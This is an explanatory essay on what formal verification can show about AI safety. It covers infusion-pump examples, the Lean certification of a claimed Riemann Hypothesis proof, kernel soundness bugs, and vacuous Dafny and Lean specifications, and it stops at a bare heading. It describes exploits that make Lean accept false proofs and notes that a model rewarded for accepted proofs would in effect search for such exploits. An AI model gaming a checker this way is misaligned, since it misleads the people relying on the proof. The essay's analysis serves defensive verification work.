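# Can machine-checked proofs and computations establish that an AI system is safe without human interpretation?

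## What does a verification tool report?

Formal verification is the practice of proving that a system has a precisely stated property, with a computer checking the steps. Engineers have used it for decades on microchips, operating systems and cryptographic software. Researchers now also apply it to neural networks, the ordinary software around them, and code that AI systems write. It is attractive partly because a large neural network contains far too many numbers for anyone to read, and a computer can check a proof about the network without anyone reading them. If people could rely on a program that reported "safe" after a calculation no person had followed, the safety of an AI system would no longer depend on somebody understanding that system. How far this can work depends on what verification tools report, which is much narrower than "safe".

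### Testing, proof and the verifier's question

Testing a system on some inputs can reveal a fault, but passing every test shows only that the system worked on those inputs. A proof also covers the inputs that weren't tried. The small operating system core seL4 has one of the best-known proofs in the field, and its developers say that testing can show that bugs are present, while proof can show that they are absent.

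When the possible inputs are few enough, testing all of them amounts to a proof. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, describes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight on/off inputs. Those inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, and getting TRUE for every one proves that the circuit always outputs TRUE. Testing every case quickly becomes impractical as inputs get larger. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible values, so a tool must reason about them in bulk to cover them all.

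Every verification method checks whether a system S satisfies a property Φ in an environment E. S is a formal model, a mathematical description of the system. E describes the conditions the system may face, such as which inputs can arrive, how the hardware behaves and what an attacker can do. Φ is the specification, the formal statement of the property to be proved. The tool returns "yes" or "no", though in practice it may also run out of time or stop without an answer. A "no" often comes with a counterexample, an input or sequence of events that violates Φ. Somebody has to write down S, E and Φ beforehand, and the tool takes all three as given.

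### Proof assistants, solvers and certificates

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. A part called the kernel, which its designers keep small, accepts or rejects the finished proof. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), gives the example of a bad proof that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if some whole number k gives n = 2k + 1. The bad proof uses k = 2, but 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, so Lean rejects it.

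It makes no difference whether k = 2 came from a mathematician, a search program or a language model. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide to the kernel, calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. The search for a proof can be however complicated or buggy, provided that it ends in something a small program can check. So a proof can be verified even if nobody fully understands it. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean to check a theorem of Peter Scholze, who had lingering doubts about his own argument. According to de Moura, the team verified and simplified that argument "without fully understanding it".

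Automated solvers need even less from the user. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true/false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers and other kinds of data. To prove that a system never misbehaves, you write a formula that describes misbehaviour and check that the solver reports "unsatisfiable", meaning that no values make the formula true. A model checker explores every state that a system can reach and looks for a forbidden one.

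*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) starts from an asymmetry in what solvers report. If a formula is satisfiable, the solver can print values that satisfy it, and anyone can check them by plugging them in. A safety claim needs the opposite answer, "unsatisfiable", which comes with no values to check.

The remedy is a certificate, a record that lets another program check the verdict independently. Philipp's example has two variables and four conditions:

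1. x or y
2. x or not-y
3. not-x or y
4. not-x or not-y

If x is false, condition 1 forces y to be true and condition 2 forces y to be false, so x must be true. But if x is true, condition 3 forces y to be true and condition 4 forces y to be false, so no values satisfy all the conditions. The certificate lists these two steps and the numbers of the conditions each one uses. Because a checker only has to check the listed steps, it can be small enough for people to prove it correct.

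A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false statement, and complete if it eventually accepts every true statement of the kind it handles. Soundness matters much more for safety, because an unsound tool can certify a dangerous system, whereas an incomplete one sometimes fails to certify a safe one. Philipp openly gives up completeness, writing that when one of his checkers rejects a correct certificate, that "costs coverage, never soundness". So an incomplete tool's failure to certify a system is not evidence that the system is dangerous.

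### A capped infusion

Suppose that an AI system in a hospital reads a patient's monitors and proposes a rate x, in millilitres per hour, for a pump that delivers a drug into a vein. Nobody knows how the network arrives at x. Engineers therefore put a filter between the network and the pump:

f(x) = max(0, min(x, 30))

The filter leaves a proposal of 12 unchanged, lowers 500 to 30, and raises −4 to 0. Here S is the filter f, E allows x to be any real number, and Φ is the statement that f(x) ≤ 30.

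To prove that f(x) is at most 30, let m be min(x, 30), the smaller of x and 30. Then m is at most 30. Since f(x) = max(0, m) is either 0 or m, it is also at most 30. A proof assistant would quickly accept this proof, and a solver asked for an x with f(x) > 30 would return "unsatisfiable".

The four-line argument doesn't depend on any property of the network, so the bound holds even if the network is broken or replaced.

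In a notice on pump programming, the US patient-safety organisation ECRI describes two patients who were receiving the sedative propofol. A resident believed that one patient's dose was 30 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, but the pump was running at 30 millilitres per hour, which for this patient came to 87 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The overdose contributed to dangerously low blood pressure. A nurse reported that the other patient's propofol was "at 30", probably meaning the same weight-based dose. That pump was also running at 30 millilitres per hour, which for this patient came to 68 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The patient's blood pressure dropped and staff had difficulty rousing them.

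Both pumps were running at 30 millilitres per hour, so both satisfied Φ, and the cap would not have changed either rate. The doses differed because the same flow means more drug per kilogram in a lighter patient. At propofol's usual concentration of 10 milligrams per millilitre, the two figures would fit people of roughly 57 and 74 kilograms. The confusion arose over units, which do not appear in the theorem because the 30 in f(x) ≤ 30 is a bare number. If the pump read the filter's output in some other unit, the patient would get a different dose even though the theorem remained true.

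The filter also has to be installed in the pump. In June 2025 the manufacturer Baxter began a recall, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the cause as employee error. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Baxter SIGMA Spectrum Infusion Pump V6* (2025) gives the reason as pumps that "may have an incorrect version of software". According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Issues High-Risk Safety Communication for Baxter Infusion Pump Recall* (2025), V6 pumps may have received the V8 model's software and V8 pumps the V6 model's, although the two models have different pumping mechanisms. A proof about the V6 software would still have been correct, but it would not have applied to a V6 pump running other software.

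Staff sometimes bypass the safeguard. *Sentinel Event Alert 63*, from the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, cites a 2016 study in which bypassing the smart pump or its library of drug limits made up about 10% of infusion errors and policy violations. The safeguard can also fail to act on some route to the patient. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) covers 13,613 pumps that may, under certain conditions, start delivery without first warning that the dose is beyond a limit. Neither notice mentions AI or formal proof, but a correct theorem about a filter could likewise fail to protect anyone if people bypass the filter or it fails to act on some route.

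### Five links from "yes" to "safe"

To get from "the tool returned yes" to "the system is safe", five things have to be true:

1. The checker is sound.
2. The statement means what people claim it means.
3. The proved object is the deployed one.
4. The assumptions about the surroundings hold.
5. The property is enough for safety.

Verification researchers use the term "trusted base" for everything that must be right for a verdict to hold but that nobody has proved. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) calls the trusted base the main threat to the validity of a verification result, and says that every proof about a real-world artefact has one.

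A machine-checked proof in pure mathematics requires trust in only a few things. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), a computer-assisted proof about sorting, relies on Isabelle's proof checking and one component specific to the work, the formal statement of the problem. The first is a question of soundness and the second of meaning. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, credits this distinction to the computer scientist Robert Pollack: whether a proof is derivable in a given formal system is a formal question, which a small program can settle, while whether it has its claimed meaning outside that system is an informal one. Lean's manual makes the same distinction. Even its strictest procedure, built for proofs that may be malicious, assumes that the statement being proved contains no human error.

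For a deployed system, people also need correspondence, a match between the object in the proof and the thing that runs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that believing a theorem about a program requires trust in the kernel, but extending the theorem to the compiled program also requires trust in the compiler. The match could fail for the infusion filter because its proof is about real numbers, while most processors compute with floating-point numbers, which include a special value called "not a number" that is neither above nor below 30. If a programmer wrote the filter as "if x is greater than 30, output 30, otherwise output x", it would output this value unchanged.

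The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists working hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The seL4 developers think readers should worry about these far more than about the proof checker. That seems right for a mature proof assistant, but less so for large solvers, since Philipp reports soundness defects in five of them. Some of these assumptions could in principle be proved, but others can't. *Igloo* (2020), a method for verifying distributed systems, gives the attacker model as an assumption that formal proof cannot remove. Assumptions also remain when AI writes the proofs. According to *Pre-QED* (2026), the trusted base of OSS-Verify, a project that has AI generate proofs about software libraries, still includes the proof checker and the assumption that the modelled processor and operating system match the real ones.

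Someone must still choose the property to verify, and in ordinary practice the hospital does. A smart pump's "hard stop" refuses a dose outside the range that the institution has set, whereas staff can override a "soft stop" (Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman, 2020, in *Making Healthcare Safer III*). The FDA advises pharmacists to keep evaluating whether those ranges are safe. A patient also needs a lower limit, because a filter that always outputs 0 satisfies f(x) ≤ 30, and a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug could die without it.

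People who audit AI systems can set out all five links and the evidence for each in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Two meanings of "without human interpretation"

The phrase "without human interpretation" can mean that nobody understands the network's internals. The infusion proof requires no such understanding, since it would hold for any network. Similarly, running all 256 inputs through ARC's circuit proves that the output is always TRUE but doesn't show why. The reason is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and the last gate joins them with an OR, so one half is always true. Finding that reason takes insight into the circuit, which the brute-force proof doesn't need. Interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, is one way to look for such reasons. ARC itself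 is looking for mathematical explanations that no person would need to put into words.

The phrase can also mean that nobody judges what the tool's output means, which is a much stronger condition. The infusion proof falls far short of it, because somebody decided that 30 was the right number, that it stood for millilitres per hour, and that every route to the patient ran through the filter.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) distinguishes structural understanding, which concerns what a system is made of, from assurance understanding, which concerns what evidence supports trust in the system and what that evidence leaves out. A proof can remove much of the need for structural understanding, but people may still need assurance understanding because "A proof is evidence within a model and set of assumptions."

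Philipp's own project goes about as far as anyone has in removing people from the process. AI agents write every theory, proof and line of code, and no person reviews the code or the proofs. A person still reviews each specification to decide whether it matches the intended meaning.

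## Can a proof be trusted when no person can read it?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note claiming that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof exists only as Lean source code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read. A day later the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. Few proofs have ever depended so heavily on a checker, so it is a good test of soundness, the first link in the chain from "yes" to "safe".

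Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function ζ(s), which takes a complex number s as input and encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these the trivial zeros. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2.

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that volunteers who unpacked the code found around 819,000 theorems and lemmas but no comments, and that Alpöge admits he has not mastered large parts of the argument. Alpöge later wrote, in a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." He also explained that a 250,000-page prose version, which much of the press had taken literally, was a joke. If the checker is sound, none of this counts against the proof.

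### What the certifiers checked

Eight days before the release Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had written a blog post with four questions to ask whenever someone claims to have verified a proof in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists them:

1. Is the statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
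4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

The certifiers used these criteria in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November.

Only people could settle the first. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described twenty months earlier, when there was no proof to fit it to. In ordinary notation it reads:

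For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, whereas Lean gives every function a value everywhere. The line is short, but it uses Mathlib's definition of ζ, which uses definitions of complex numbers, infinite sums and much else. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and Maier says people reread the definitions after the release.

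Volunteers also tested the statement using Robin's inequality, which mathematicians have long known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The inequality is σ(n) < e^γ · n · log log n for every n above 5040, where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n (for example, σ(6) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12) and γ is a constant of about 0.577. The volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to obtain a Lean proof of the inequality. Someone who distrusts Mathlib's zeta function can read this inequality instead, since it doesn't involve the zeta function. If a mistake had made Mathlib's version of the hypothesis trivially true, that version would almost certainly have been too weak to yield Robin's inequality.

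Compiling the code was mechanical, and dozens of people who built the library got the same raw proof file. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a rebuild on an isolated machine with no network, which reproduced the file of more than 61.5 billion bytes exactly. The isolation mattered because Lean source code can run programs while it compiles, and such a program could fetch or alter something without the builder knowing. Volunteers also confirmed that the Mathlib files in the build were identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored definition of ζ. These matches show that everyone was checking the same proof, but not that the proof is correct.

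The third criterion guards against proving the wrong statement. Somewhere in 17 million lines, an author could define something easy, call it the Riemann Hypothesis, and prove that instead. So the communities wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains the official statement, which experts vetted. Two tools, comparator and the compare function of a checker named con-leche, then mechanically confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. People had long wanted a dependable tool for this. On Lean's discussion forum, Rute (2025) argued that if such a tool ever passed a proof that used an extra axiom or proved a different statement, developers should treat the failure like a bug in the kernel.

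An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without proving it. If the library had added the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom, a one-line "proof" would have compiled. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on without any human judgement, and for Alpöge's five main theorems (the classical hypothesis and four generalisations) the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms. Accepting those three does take judgement, but mathematicians accepted them long ago, and one is a form of the familiar axiom of choice. A text search also found no uses of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

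For the last criterion, several independent
programs checked the exported proof. The export contains definitions and proof steps but no code that could run, so a malicious program hidden in the source could not interfere with the checkers. They included Lean's official kernel, lean4lean, which is written in Lean, and nanoda, which is written in Rust and took 28 minutes according to Xataka. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof of their own correctness.

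The communities listed the official kernel among the checkers that had passed the export. But according to Maier's account of the morning after, the official kernel had accepted every module separately and was still running over the whole export. Comparator had finished checking the combined proof of Robin's inequality, but the kernel stages of its run on the main proof, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for, were still going. No checker had rejected anything, and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who kept a public log of the checks, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

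The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, so the author's employer had an obvious interest in the result. That would be a serious worry if readers had to rely on Alpöge's or Claude's word, but anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the checks.

### Bugs in the kernel

Most of Lean lies outside the kernel. A large component, the elaborator, turns what people or AI systems write into the elementary steps the kernel checks. Carneiro (2024), who wrote lean4lean, describes the kernel's type checker as "a kind of backup plan" for bugs in the elaborator. Some of Alpöge's code used commands that skip the elaborator's usual checks. Skipping them is legitimate, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, so the kernel's track record matters.

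According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel over its whole release history. Lean 4 added features to the underlying rules, and the existing soundness proof no longer directly applied. Carneiro treats this as a cautionary tale, in which "mistakes in both the theory and the implementation happen as a matter of course". He found a soundness bug himself while proving parts of the Lean 4 kernel correct.

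In the summer of 2026, people found several more flaws within about two months, all with help from AI. Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, discovered that a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of False, the statement that is never true. Since anything follows from False, one such bug is enough to "prove" the Riemann Hypothesis, or that an AI system is safe. But the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, and Lean's developers noted in their release of 22 July that a program in that position already had more direct ways to cheat. Using comparator to check an inert export prevents the attack.

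Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. Kumar's code contained no "sorry" and Lean accepted it. The code exploited a missing check in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, which are data types whose definitions use other data types. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that Kiran Gopinathan reduced this to a short proof of False on 28 July, and that the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. This bug was much more serious than Hulin's because an exploit survived the export and, as Lean's notice warns, worked even with comparator.

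The third flaw was outside the kernel. In September the security firm Trail of Bits used a fault in a function that extracts parts of strings to make Lean 4.33.1 display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Its researchers had been testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

In each case someone was looking for flaws and published what they found. Kumar also chose a famous open problem, so everybody knew at once that something was wrong. A false theorem about a braking controller, for example, would not have attracted that attention.

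One response is to check the proof for signs of cheating. Buzzard did this with an earlier proof by Claude, a 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It returned about 100 lines, which he inspected and found to define a convenience command. He judged it extremely unlikely that a hack had completed the proof, because the code plainly developed the mathematics the theorem needs. This was an expert's judgement of the proof's content, which a kernel cannot provide, and it depended partly on the agent not having missed a line.

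### How much does another checker add?

The other response is to run more checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to appear in another version written by someone else in a different language. How much this helps depends on why the checkers fail.

Suppose two checkers each have a 1 in 100 chance of accepting a certain bad proof. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both accept it is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. But if half of each checker's errors come from a shared cause, such as an ambiguity in Lean's rules that both programmers resolved in the same wrong way, both will accept the bad proof at least 1 time in 200. Adding more checkers with the same weakness doesn't lower that minimum.

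This arithmetic also assumes that the bad proof is an accident, but Kumar's was deliberate. The checker nanoda did not have the bug he had found in Lean's kernel, but it had a different one. He wrote a single proof that exploited both bugs, as the Lean developers acknowledge in the same notice. Both programs accepted it even though they were written separately and their bugs were unrelated, which is about as much independence as anyone could hope for.

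When someone is searching for a proof that will pass, the risk depends mainly on whether any file exists that all the checkers wrongly accept, and hardly at all on how rarely they err together by chance. A company that trained a model by rewarding it for accepted proofs would be running such a search, whether it meant to or not. If Alpöge's proof were wrong, it would have had to get past the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers. That seems very unlikely, mostly because of the number and variety of the checkers and the months of bug-hunting before the release, and only a little because multiplying their error rates gives a small probability.

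According to Lean's release notes, some of the bugs the developers fixed could also affect proofs checked with comparator, "unless external checkers like nanoda are used as well".

### The assumption at the bottom

Extra kernels can't help if the fault is in the rules. If Lean's logic permitted a contradiction, every flawless kernel would accept a proof of False. The formal proof for con-leche and con-ron is new in that it covers the rules as well as the programs. It establishes, "relative to set theory", that they cannot accept a false proof. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026) reports that, as recently as January 2026, the soundness proof for Lean's logic existed only on paper.

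A relative proof translates Lean into set theory, interpreting each type as a set and each statement as a claim about sets. It then shows for each of Lean's rules that if the claims going into a step are true of sets, so is the claim that comes out. False translates to a false claim about sets, so no sequence of steps can end there. Therefore, if set theory is free of contradictions, Lean is too.

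The set theory that corresponds to Lean's logic is slightly stronger than ZFC, the standard axioms, which are enough for most mathematics. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, cite earlier work showing that Lean's logic is equiconsistent with ZFC plus infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, so that if either system is free of contradictions, both are. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller ones by the ordinary operations of set theory, and ZFC cannot prove that any exist. Bresolin and Mamino add that a formula of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of them, is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in the extended set theory. The Riemann Hypothesis can be written as such a formula, so a correct Lean proof of it guarantees that a proof exists in the extended set theory, even if nobody ever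 writes one out.

If Lean's logic is consistent, Lean cannot prove its own soundness without further assumptions. This follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. Let L be Lean's logic, and let Con(L) be the statement that no proof in L ends in False. Suppose a checker accepts every valid proof in L. A proof that this checker never accepts a false statement would also prove Con(L), because False is itself a false statement. Gödel showed that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes ordinary arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. L meets both conditions. So if L is consistent, it contains no proof of Con(L), and therefore no proof that the checker is sound.

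An inconsistent system, on the other hand, proves everything, including its own consistency, so a logic that proved this about itself would be one to avoid. People can prove L consistent in a stronger system, but that system's consistency then needs proof too, so at some point they have to assume that a system is consistent. Gödel's theorem does allow a more modest proof that a program correctly follows L's rules, which Carneiro is writing piece by piece for lean4lean.

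The consistency of set theory is probably the part of a deployed system's trusted base least likely to cause harm. Mathematicians have worked in ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, and set theorists routinely work with inaccessible cardinals. The trusted base also includes the software used to check the soundness proofs of con-leche and con-ron, and the hardware that runs those checkers.

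### Mathematics without the certificate

On 6 October 2026, six weeks before Alpöge's note, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with much patchier checking. The manuscripts covered 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to OpenAI's repository, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

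OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Press accounts don't make clear whether any of the three had a Lean proof, so they can't serve as a clean comparison between checked and unchecked work. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step if someone had written it in Lean.

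Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to turn out correct or fixable. He worries about the more than half of the proofs that no one has verified in Lean, because he thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, found seven relevant, and came across only one with a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified papers first. This would have spared mathematicians some work, because readers of an unchecked machine-written proof have to do the checking that its producer skipped.

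A Lean proof supports only the statement written in Lean. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the two did not correspond, so the Lean proof did not verify the paper's argument. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

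OpenAI's next claim was that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The five physicists who assessed it checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines, corresponded to the problem. They relied on the machine to check the steps, which seems the right division of work. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they wrote of the accompanying 1,147-page proof in ordinary language that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

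### An older quarrel

Philosophers were arguing about unreadable proofs long before Lean existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, by reducing the problem to a long list of special arrangements and having a computer check them. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could go through this proof and see that it works. He argued that belief in the theorem was therefore empirical, because it rested on an experiment with a machine. He compared it with a community that accepts theorems on the word of a genius named Simon, who seems infallible. Tymoczko denied that "Simon says" was a proof, though it might be a good reason to believe a theorem.

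Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that people are entitled, unless they have reason for doubt, to rely on memory, on other people and on a computer in much the same way. A mathematician halfway through a long proof relies on memory for the early steps, yet few people would say that this makes the result an empirical discovery about the mathematician's memory. On Burge's view, knowledge gained through a computer proof could still be a priori, meaning that its justification does not depend on experience.

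Tymoczko seems factually right about the Riemann Hypothesis. The certifiers relied on observing that certain programs ran, that certain files matched, and that certain people had looked for bugs. But human refereeing is empirical in the same way, and often weaker. Twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and declared themselves 99% certain. Hales then worked from 2003 to 2014 to have a machine check it. Buzzard argued in 2019 that no human, alive or dead, knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong* quotes him as saying that mathematicians accepted it because "the elders have decreed that the proof is OK". That is uncomfortably close to accepting a proof because Simon says it is correct. A kernel at least applies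 fixed, published rules, which neither Simon nor Claude can be said to do, and this is a good reason to have a kernel check Claude's proofs.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a different objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, discussing and simplifying it and using it elsewhere, until any serious mistake has probably surfaced. A machine's proof that a program is correct would be too long and dull for anyone to put through that process, so they thought it should give nobody much confidence. They added that a programmer whose verifier prints "VERIFIED" still would not know how reliable or safe his program was. This warning concerns the later links in the chain, and nothing in the Riemann case weakens it.

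Their prediction about formal proofs has held up less well. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes their remark that "for almost all theorems no such deduction ever took place or ever will", then presents case studies in which including such deductions took a manageable amount of effort. In November 2026, a community of mathematicians became fully confident in a theorem within a day, although no one had digested the proof.

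There was still a social process, but people now applied it to the shared definitions and checking tools rather than to each proof. They had spent years reading Mathlib's definitions, attacking the kernel, writing rival kernels and arguing on forums about what a comparison tool should guarantee. This work carries over from one theorem to the next, whereas refereeing a paper mostly serves that paper. Robert Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998) had similarly advised sceptics to rerun the proof through a simple checker they trust and to examine the statement and its definitions themselves.

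Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, said a proof that passes the computer's check will very probably satisfy him too, but that he still has to do the work. For many purposes, this lack of understanding doesn't matter. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and if the proof is correct, they now hold without that assumption.

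The gap does matter when somebody wants to go beyond the exact statement proved. Alpöge's generalised theorems cover one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, and mathematicians would like to know whether the argument extends to broader families. A reader who understood the proof might have a good idea of whether it does, but the checkers can only accept or reject a further proof that someone supplies. An engineer with a machine-made proof about last month's version of a system would have much the same problem with this month's version.

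The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. It requires publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, a process similar to the one De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. In December 2026 it had not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

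## Does the proved statement say what people take it to say?

People usually want to rely on a claim in ordinary language, such as "this routine sorts a list" or "nobody can read this network's traffic". If the formal statement differs from that claim, even a flawless proof of the statement may give no reason to believe the claim. A university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, describes a match between the statement and the claim as the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee.

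### Four ways to prove the wrong thing

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers annotate a routine with "requires" lines, which give assumptions about its inputs, and "ensures" lines, which give guarantees about its output, as *AxDafny* (2026) explains. In the routine below, an engineer meant to accept patients weighing between 2 and 200 kilograms but typed the limits in the wrong order:

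```
method Rate(weight: real) returns (r: real)
  requires 200.0 <= weight <= 2.0
  ensures r <= 30.0
{ r := 500.0; }
```

No weight is both at least 200 and at most 2. In logic, "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false, so Dafny accepts the guarantee that r is at most 30, even though the routine always returns 500. It would also accept a guarantee that r is above 1,000. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true.

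A guarantee can also be too weak. This sorting routine promises only that its output is in order:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{ b := []; }
```

The routine ignores its input and returns an empty list. Dafny accepts the routine because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. A second guarantee, that the output b contains the same items as the input a, each the same number of times, would rule this out.

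Weak guarantees are harder to notice when they have reassuring names. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine that should return the largest number in a list. The routine guarantees that its answer satisfies a condition called MaxCorrect, which requires only that the answer isn't negative. Given 5, 3 and 7, the routine returns 0 and still meets its guarantee.

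Another fault is a formal definition that differs from the ordinary notion of the same name. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Suppose someone wants to prove that a pump never delivers more than 30 millilitres in total, and expresses this by saying that the amount left is never below zero:

```
theorem never_over (delivered : Nat) : 30 - delivered ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
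```

If the pump has delivered 500 millilitres, Lean computes 30 − 500 as 0, and the theorem still holds. It holds for every pump, including one that empties its bag into the patient.

Research mathematicians run into the same problem. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, an AI system that searches for Lean proofs, on open questions posed by Paul Erdős. Two of the questions concerned the "density" of a set of whole numbers. One reading is natural density, the limit that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. If the share keeps fluctuating and never approaches a limit, mathematicians use the lower or upper density, the lowest or highest value that the share keeps coming close to. AlphaProof Nexus found proofs for the natural-density reading,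 which led people to amend one question to lower density and the other to upper density. The system then settled the amended questions.

Finally, an author can add an axiom that assumes the conclusion:

```
def f (x : Int) : Int := x
axiom capped : ∀ x, f x ≤ 30
theorem safe (x : Int) : f x ≤ 30 := capped x
```

This "filter" returns its input unchanged, but Lean accepts the theorem. Anyone who lists the theorem's axioms, as the certifiers of the Riemann proof did, will find "capped" among them. If the author had instead made the same assumption a hypothesis of the theorem, it would not appear in that list, and a reader would have to spot it in the statement. An early formal version of Erdős Problem 124 contained an unintended hypothesis. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of Lean problem statements, an AI system called Aristotle solved the problem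 without using the extra hypothesis, so the result still held.

### KRACK

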